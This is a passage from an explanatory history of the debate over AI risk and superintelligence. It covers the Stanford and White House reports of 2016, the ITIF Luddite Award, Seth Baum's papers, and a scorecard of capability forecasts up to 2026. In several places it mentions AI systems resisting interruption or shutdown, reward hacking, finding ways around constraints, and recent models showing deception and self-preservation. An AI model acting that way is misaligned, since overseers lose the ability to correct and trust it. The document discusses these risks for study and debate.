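where λ sets how much change matters. Suppose careful cleaning earns 10 points and makes 20 units of change, since moving dirt is also a change. Knocking over the vase saves time worth 1 more point but makes 3 more units of change. The robot then spares the vase only if λ is above 1/3. If λ is above 1/2, though, the penalty for cleaning at all exceeds the reward, so the robot does nothing.

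Designers also have to decide what to measure change against. If they use the state of the room when the robot started, the robot has a reason to stop a child from moving a chair. They could instead use what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but then the robot must be able to predict that.

People with very different worries found this agenda useful. When the White House asked for public comments on AI that summer, Alex Kozak of X, Google's former research laboratory, endorsed the five problems as the right ones for companies to consider when making products safer. Bostrom's institute recommended four topics to address long-term concerns, and two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were among those five. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces both comments.

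Bostrom's other two topics, which weren't among the five, were how to infer what people want when they don't always act rationally, and interruptibility, or how to keep a learning machine from resisting people who want to stop it. Interruptibility is the practical form of Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and Armstrong had just written a paper on it with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. So some research closer to the fears about superintelligence had also reached a leading laboratory.

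MIRI's Andrew Critch, in his own comment to the White House, questioned whether ordinary methods would be enough. Machine-learning researchers often build something and see what happens, because this is faster than working out the result in advance. Critch thought this was the wrong way to develop a superintelligent machine, which might find clever ways around its constraints. He wanted researchers to attack their own systems, as computer-security experts do. His objection shows that the new approach left open whether a solution that works for a cleaning robot would also work for a machine that understands the solution and has a reason to defeat it.

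### Stanford's hundred-year study

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, which Horvitz had proposed in 2014, published its first report on September 1, 2016. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, chaired the 17-member panel that wrote it, which included Brooks and Etzioni. Horvitz was on the committee that asked the panel to forecast AI's effects on a typical North American city by 2030.

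The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The study's panel wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to in the near future, and that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". The panel also warned that fear could slow AI down or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making it safe.

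The panel's study of AI up to 2030 could support a conclusion about whether AI posed an imminent threat. But the panel gave no argument in its summary for the much stronger claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Most of the fellows who answered Etzioni's survey that year expected superintelligence eventually.

Tegmark called the claim of impossibility controversial. Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat but disagreed with the implication that there was no long-term risk. Etzioni called the report "a coming-of-age moment for the field" and said that "the fearmongering is not based on any data". gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe* reports all three reactions.

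The panel's conclusion partly reflected how it treated disagreement. Barbara Grosz, who had chaired the committee that appointed the panel, recalled with Stone in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the panel had deliberately given little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic. This is a reasonable way to correct exaggerated news stories, but it means that readers can't treat the report as an independent test of the pessimists' arguments. Horvitz nevertheless used the finding to answer public fears, placing it under the heading "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'" in slides from that December, *100 year study on AI* (2016).

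Grosz and Stone also wrote that the report had helped shape a series of White House workshops and the reports that came out of them. Its influence on the workshops is doubtful, because the White House had announced them in May and begun holding them well before the report was published in September. The White House's main report cited Stanford's for a history of AI, not for its view of superintelligence.

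### The White House report

The National Science and Technology Council published "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" on October 12, 2016. The report explained the intelligence explosion fairly, including the possibility of human extinction, and then concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

Their reason was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, and fund research on more distant capabilities and how people might manage them. This is a good argument for research that is worth doing anyway. It is less convincing about how much to spend or whether to slow down a particular kind of AI, because those decisions depend on how great the danger is.

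The council relied on what it called the consensus of "the private-sector expert community" that general AI was at least decades away. It didn't say who belonged to this community, and in a note it put the range of expert opinion at anywhere from 2030 to centuries away. In a covering letter, two senior officials wrote that machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years.

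Elsewhere the report cited a survey in which half of the researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance by 2040. Müller and Bostrom's survey had the same overall median date for a 50% chance, and a median date of 2022 for a 10% chance. A straight line between those two points gives about 41% by 2036, which is too high to call "very unlikely". Even the median dates from the most-cited authors, 2024 and 2050, give about 28%. The council had good reasons to distrust such surveys, but it replaced their figures with a consensus that readers couldn't check.

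Skeptics had certainly made their case to the White House. It received 161 public comments, and MIRI published extracts from some of them:

- AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. It also wanted the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering".
- A group of AI specialists within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts". It thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come.
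- The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".
- The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wrote that fears of rogue AI assumed that machines could become sentient.

The final report resembles AAAI's comment most closely. It also discounted superintelligence for the time being, and it recommended that AI researchers and safety engineers work together toward a mature field of AI safety engineering. But it attributed this idea to a workshop on safety and control, so the idea may not have come from AAAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, many speakers at the earlier workshops had also put short-term problems first.

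President Barack Obama took a similar position in an interview with Wired magazine. According to the World Economic Forum (2016), he said most people were worried about losing their jobs to machines, not about the singularity. He saw some sense in watching for signs of general intelligence, so that people could see it coming and work out what to do. The council's report likewise recommended monitoring progress. Researchers told the White House that one useful sign would be a robot that could do the full range of housecleaning as well as a person.

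People on both sides liked the report. MIRI called it very promising because it recommended research on long-term risks. Etzioni, in his reply to Dafoe and Russell, wrote that it had partly relieved his concern about how the media were presenting Bostrom's work. Bill Hibbard, who had defended Bostrom's book against Searle, was less pleased. According to the report, many people compared AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) suspected that this was a deliberate understatement to avoid alarming the public, though he offered no direct evidence of that motive.

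Galanos, by contrast, traced how prestigious commentators influenced government documents. The White House report shows signs of both influences, since it mentions the recent statements by industry leaders before setting most of their concerns aside.

### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, gave an annual "Luddite Award" for what it considered the worst opposition to innovation. The award was named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. On December 21, 2015, ITIF nominated "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Hawking, along with nine other nominees (ITIF, 2015). One of the nine was people who wanted to ban autonomous weapons. Chomsky dismissed the singularity but had signed a letter that summer calling for such a ban.

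ITIF (2016) announced in January that the alarmists had won a public vote with 27%. People chose to take part, so the result doesn't measure public opinion. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and acknowledged that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk. But he argued that doomsday stories "spook" policymakers and the public, and would probably reduce support for AI research.

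Russell and Tegmark had replied to the nomination on Christmas Eve. They wrote that if Turing, Gates and Musk were Luddites, the word had lost its meaning. They denied wanting to slow AI research. They also pointed out that AI had attracted record investment during the two years of warnings, including a billion dollars for OpenAI, a new research company that Musk had helped to fund (Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*).

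Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, so the figures don't rule out harm. But Atkinson, who had predicted harm, gave no example of a grant or project canceled out of fear. Russell and Tegmark also argued that an accident would do more damage to AI's reputation than a warning would. Their example was the "Flash Crash", a sudden fall in American share prices in 2010 in which automated trading played a part.

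### Baum on doubt as a political tool

In his 2018 paper "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool", Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether anyone might exploit skepticism about superintelligence for political ends. He compared it with doubts about climate change and the dangers of tobacco, which companies had paid to spread. AI companies might one day have the same motive, to avoid regulation. Baum thought a campaign to spread doubt about superintelligence would probably succeed, because the subject is so uncertain and companies could quote the many sincere skeptics.

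Baum thought most of the debate so far had been honest, and he didn't accuse those skeptics of bad faith. The record supports him, since Chomsky, Brooks and Searle had held their views about AI for decades before anyone proposed to regulate superintelligence. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because cigarette companies were disputing evidence about people who had already died, whereas nobody had built a superintelligent machine. A company may also have a financial motive to describe its product as dangerously powerful, since doing so can attract investors.

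The Chamber of Commerce's comment comes closer to what Baum feared, because a business lobby was giving the government a reason not to worry. The reason was a poor one, since Russell and Bostrom had both written that the danger didn't depend on consciousness. But there is no sign that the Chamber knew this, and many people with nothing to gain also mistakenly assumed that an AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous.

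Baum addressed mistakes of this kind in "Countering Superintelligence Misinformation", also from 2018. Drawing on research about false beliefs, he argued that preventing misinformation from spreading is better than correcting it afterward, because people often keep believing a claim after seeing it refuted. This advice is useful for claims about what Bostrom wrote, which anyone can check, but it is much harder to apply to forecasts. In 2018 nobody could show that "centuries away" was misinformation, so suppressing that view would have meant suppressing a legitimate opinion.

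Logan and Braga (2020), who had argued that machines would never be smarter than people, reprinted both papers in their collection *AI and the Singularity*. The last of ten facts about machine learning for beginners in their introduction is that AI won't become self-aware and destroy humanity, so readers can stop worrying about "superintelligence". This repeats the misunderstanding about consciousness in a book that includes Baum's paper on preventing misinformation.

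### Respectability or stigma?

The skeptics arguably helped the field. They objected to science-fiction language and vague predictions, and safety researchers responded with problems that others could test. "Concrete Problems" cited critics for this reason. The letter attracted skeptics such as LeCun and Etzioni, who would probably have been put off by an appeal about extinction.

The other reading is that ridicule kept people away from a serious subject. Scott Alexander's memory of how people dismissed AI risk around 2007 is some evidence for this, and the statements from researchers quoted on Slate Star Codex are stronger evidence. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote that he was "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles" when he introduced his interest in the singularity. Russell reported that senior researchers who had never expressed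 concern publicly were telling him privately that the field needed to take the issue very seriously.

These statements show that some researchers were reluctant to speak, but not how much research that reluctance prevented. Estimating that would require examples such as rejected grants or students whose supervisors had warned them off the subject. If Russell was right about his colleagues, though, the two readings are compatible, because the letter's cautious language would have been valuable partly for letting people with private worries support safety research without risking their reputations.

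*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how people interested in existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, built up AI safety without waiting for AI researchers to approve. They used online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues criticized this community and thought that its members' moral convictions shaped what they accepted as knowledge. Their account suggests that skepticism in universities could not have stopped the work entirely, because its supporters had other places to meet and other sources of money. But people who worked mainly with others who shared their views may have heard fewer good objections.

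The history of research on side effects makes it hard to blame the delay on stigma alone. Etzioni and Weld published their example of the file-deleting program in 1994, 22 years before Amodei and his colleagues described the robot and the vase. Their paper appeared at a mainstream AI conference and did not depend on a belief in superintelligence, so other researchers could have pursued the problem without being taken for cranks. Most AI programs of the time worked only in laboratories or on narrow tasks, where unwanted side effects seldom did much harm, and researchers had the more urgent problem of getting the programs to work at all.

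## How the predictions compare with what happened

Few of the dates predicted in the early 2010s for human-level AI had arrived by December 2026, but AI had changed enough to show which forecasts were likely to be wrong. Several skeptics had also named things that researchers would have to understand before they could build human-level AI, and those claims are easier to check than a forecast for 2045.

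### What AI could do by late 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how often prime numbers occur, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long and written in a programming language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. OpenAI had solved another Millennium Prize Problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported that hundreds of long-standing problems had been solved with AI since September.

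Forecasters had not expected this so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had also drafted a 900-page proof without AI, which others were still checking, so humans may have been able to solve the problem on their own.

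Chomsky judged programs by whether they give insight, and so far this proof has given little. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it. Alpöge said that Claude had often "outpaced" him. Yet Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure that solving it would take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Alpöge and Claude solved it without anyone having a theory of how Claude thinks. That is hard to reconcile with Chomsky's assumption that the theory must come first.

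Progress in programming is easier to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times people on tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a newer Claude model had reached about 12 hours, and she described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) how quickly her forecast had gone out of date. The 12-hour figure is rough because METR had few tasks that long, and the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

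Ramez Naam, who had listed unworried AI researchers in 2015, thinks such figures mislead people about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, rather than 50%, the best time horizon on METR's benchmark in early 2026 was four hours. On real work later that year, it was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures time. It uses generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. Real work is also messier, and the instructions are often vague.

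Naam found that extrapolations from the benchmark overstated OpenAI's figure by a factor of 33, or about five doublings. If time horizons on real work doubled every four months, models would make up the difference in less than two years. But between June and October, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied.

Models are weakest where nobody can check the answer automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But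 Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complained that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

### The forecasts, scored

The table covers forecasts about what machines would be able to do, and leaves out claims about danger.

| Who and when | Prediction | Date given | Record as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test, and later the singularity arrives | 2029 and about 2045 | Both open. Programs have passed short versions of the test. |
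| McAllester, 2009 | Computers that people can easily talk to, then one that can repeatedly improve itself | Possibly within a couple of decades | Right about conversation. AI helps with AI research but doesn't do it alone. |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI | Most likely 2025, on average 2028 | The most likely year has passed. 2028 is open. |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | No singularity by 2045 | 2045 | Open, but AI built without copying the brain has gone much further than they expected. |
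| Most-cited AI authors, 2012–13 | Human-level AI | 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 | Open. |
| Chomsky, 2013 | "Eons away" from a theory of being smart | None | There is still no theory, but very capable machines didn't need one. |
| Brooks, 2014 | AI with "the intentionality of a lizard", given spectacular luck | 2044 | Open, and there is no agreed test. |
| Brooks, 2014 | AI that understands people well enough to outwit them, and means them harm | Most likely centuries | Open, but "centuries" looks much too long. |
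| Machine-learning researchers, 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2061 | Open. Researchers asked in 2024 gave 2042. |

Shane Legg of DeepMind made the boldest of these forecasts. On his blog at the end of 2011, he gave human-level AI a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. Counting from the end of 2011, that puts the peak about 14 years away and the mean about 17. For a log-normal distribution,

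mean / peak = e^(1.5σ²),

where σ measures how spread out the forecast is. Here σ is about 0.36, which puts the halfway point in about 2027 and gives roughly a 43% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026. Its absence in 2026 is therefore hardly evidence against him.

Whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists yet depends on the definition. AI can't do most human jobs as well as a typical person, if only because so many require manual work. The answer is less clear if the definition covers only work done at a computer. About a fifth of the researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll thought that AGI already existed.

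Whether Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has already come true also depends on the rules of the Turing test. In 2025, researchers in San Diego ran a version with five-minute conversations and found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a persona. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a much harder version, in which judges interview each candidate for two hours.

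In his 2014 essay on Robohub, Brooks called the timing of human-level AI "a completely open question." He applied "centuries" only to a machine with its own intentions that could outwit people. Nobody can refute that forecast before such a machine exists, but he based it on how little programs could do in 2014. Anyone who expects centuries now has to think the remaining problems are far harder than everything researchers have solved since then.

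The surveyed researchers underestimated how quickly AI would improve at language. In 2016, their median forecast for AI that could write a good high-school essay was 2026. By the start of 2023, students were using ChatGPT to write their essays.

### Brooks's own scorecard

Brooks has made himself more accountable than most forecasters. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, space travel, and robotics and AI, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year, and some are marked "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050.

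In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well but were overall "a little too optimistic". He had expected more progress on robots that help old people out of bed or carry a parcel from a van to a front door. No laboratory had shown a robot that could cross a cluttered home and deal with even a single step, which a child of three or four can do.

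Brooks asked himself whether he had seen language models coming, and answered "No and yes." In 2018 he had predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from ideas already in print. Language models fit both conditions, since the central paper had appeared in 2017, but he admitted he'd had no idea what the big thing would be. He thought language models were still unreliable. When he first used ChatGPT, its answers included calls to functions that didn't exist in Apple's software. He acknowledged that programming assistants had since made real progress, but he called the field narrow.

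By the summer he had settled every prediction dated before 2030. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists 19 that remain. Three of them concern machine minds:

- an AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse, no earlier than 2030;
- a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, no earlier than 2048;
- a robot that has any real idea of its own existence, or understands that people exist in the way a six-year-old does, not before 2050.

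Brooks defended his caution in an August 2026 essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, arguing that people confuse four processes that run at different speeds. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can build within months. Wide use takes twenty years or more, even for software, and reshaping the economy takes over fifty. His example of slow research was neural networks, which took sixty years to get from the simple artificial neurons of 1960 to language models. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, someone who appears to be Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different mistake".

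This defense works well for machines that operate in the physical world. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo, the leading American robot-taxi service, still ran only in a limited number of cities and used remote staff to help its cars when they got stuck. The defense works less well for software. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, less than three years after its release, although many of them may use it without changing how they work. None of the four time scales supports "centuries" either, because even the slowest lasts decades.

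His scoring also favors a cautious forecaster. A prediction that something will come "no earlier than 2028" counts as correct if it comes in 2029, in 2090 or never. Someone who made ten such predictions about technologies that each had a 10% chance of arriving early would expect to get nine right without any special insight. Brooks also uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but not in the promised form. He puts Waymo there because of its remote staff. That is fair given what Waymo originally promised, but it gives him another way to avoid being wrong. His list also omits proving theorems and writing programs, the areas where AI has improved fastest.

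### Capability and danger

In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined a machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In 2026, a machine helped prove it under a mathematician's direction, without doing anything of the kind. Yudkowsky was still alarmed. He said people had named the hypothesis in advance as the canary in the coal mine, and compared the news to a private company announcing that it had "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium".

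The proof supports the view that very capable machines can arrive sooner than experts expect, but it is weak evidence about what they will do. Claude didn't need extra hardware on the scale Bostrom described to solve the problem, so the proof didn't test whether it would have seized any. The newsletter Understanding AI also raised the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that models may keep solving the hardest problems while struggling to plan a wedding. Tests of how models behave when a goal conflicts with honesty or shutdown are more direct evidence about danger than any mathematical proof.

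Few people who warned of danger gave dates, but Musk was an exception. A comment under his name, which appeared briefly on Edge in November 2014, put the risk of something "seriously dangerous" happening within five years, or ten at most. The ten years passed without any disaster of the kind he had been warning about. However, the comment didn't define "seriously dangerous", so he could dispute whether the prediction failed.

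In December 2025 a skeptical paper, *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion had gained no empirical support in the sixty years since Good's article. There is now some evidence, from METR's examination of Anthropic's internal records. METR estimated that the company's index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the speedup. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic had METR redact the most important evidence.

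Even if METR is right, one doubling of speed is not an intelligence explosion. A company could double its pace with AI and then need more chips or slower experiments to make further progress.

So far no project has moved far ahead of the others, either. Mowshowitz noted that the leading models tied at 62 on one widely followed index when he compared them at reasonable settings. This fits Hanson's position in the 2008 debate better than Yudkowsky's. But the comparison covers only public models, and Alpöge worked with an internal one.

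### Who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, whose team won the 2012 image-recognition contest, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His main reason was that thousands of copies of the same network can each learn something different and share it instantly, whereas people pass on what they know slowly, by talking and writing. In August 2025 he expected such machines within five to twenty years. He has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%.

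Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that complexity might stall AI progress, changed his mind a few months after ChatGPT appeared. He told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that human-level AI, which he had thought decades or even centuries away, might come within a few years or a couple of decades. He has said that he could not carry on as before when he thought about his grandson's future. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI without goals of its own, citing signs of deception and self-preservation in recent models.

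The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind quickly. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3, an earlier language model, confidently answered nonsense questions without recognizing that they were nonsense. A year later he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to rival people. He had also believed that deep thought required loops in which a system's activity feeds back on itself, and he was amazed at what networks that pass signals in only one direction could produce.

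Some people have revised their view of what machines can do without adopting Hinton's fears. In Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik admits he clung for some time to the idea that AI would carry out tasks while people supplied the imagination. He gave up that idea because his chatbot kept suggesting better ways to frame his questions. When he asked for options for addressing a shortage of home-care workers, it also produced a political strategy he hadn't requested. He now worries that people who hand over intellectual work will lose the understanding that comes from doing it.

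These changes of mind are not independent evidence, since everyone was reacting to the same few models. But Hinton and Bengio had strong professional reasons to welcome the success of neural networks, so their alarm is harder to dismiss as prejudice against the technology.

Yann LeCun has not joined them. He argued in 2025 that making language models larger would never produce human-level AI, and at the end of that year he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to build systems that learn how the physical world works. He now objects mostly to the method, since he has said that human-level AI could be as little as a decade away. Despite their public quarrels, he and Hinton have proposed somewhat similar remedies. Hinton proposed in 2025 that developers give AI something like a mother's instincts toward a baby, and LeCun answered that they should build in empathy and submission to humans. Unlike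 Hinton, LeCun is confident that engineers can do this.

Andrew Ng said in 2025 that talk of artificial general intelligence was overblown and that, for a long time, people would be able to do many things that AI could not. Brooks, in his January 2026 scorecard, called the current wave of hype the craziest he had seen in fifty years.

### Fast progress, slow effects

A newer group of skeptics accepts most of what Hinton says about capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they doubt that its effects on society will keep pace, because people and organizations change slowly.

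Kapoor and his co-authors explain their position with a chart whose axes show how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow it down. Many AI executives take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and his co-authors place some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same quadrant, because these critics also treat superintelligence as all-powerful. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and want to fit AI into institutions as they are. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both seriously.

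Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Suppose a new drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls only from 10 years to 7.3. They want to ask next how testing could safely become faster, for instance by replacing part of it with computer simulation, whereas someone defending the status quo might stop at that calculation.

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI would be adopted slowly. They noted that in areas where mistakes are dangerous, organizations still used simple, decades-old statistical models. One reason is that complicated models fail in ways that tests don't reveal. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases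 and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

On safety, they see making AI share human aims as only one of many defenses. They expect very capable models to be widely available whatever any one developer does, so they put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. This makes sense for threats such as cyberattacks, where defenders have AI too. Resilience is less reassuring against a machine that can outplan all the defenders, which is what worried Bostrom.

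In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that treating AI as a normal technology is right "unless and until" there is a sharp break, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Kapoor and colleagues think most evaluations exaggerate how close such a break is, because they use tasks with answers that are easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Kapoor wasn't surprised that the models METR tested also did badly on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed METR's change in what it tested.

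They plan to repeat the experiment as models improve, and the results will matter more to their argument than examples of hospitals that are slow to adopt AI. Most of the obstacles they describe would do little to slow a company that uses AI to improve its own AI. Such a company needs chips and time for experiments, but it doesn't have to wait for customers or a change in the law, whereas a new drug needs patients, regulators and years of trials.
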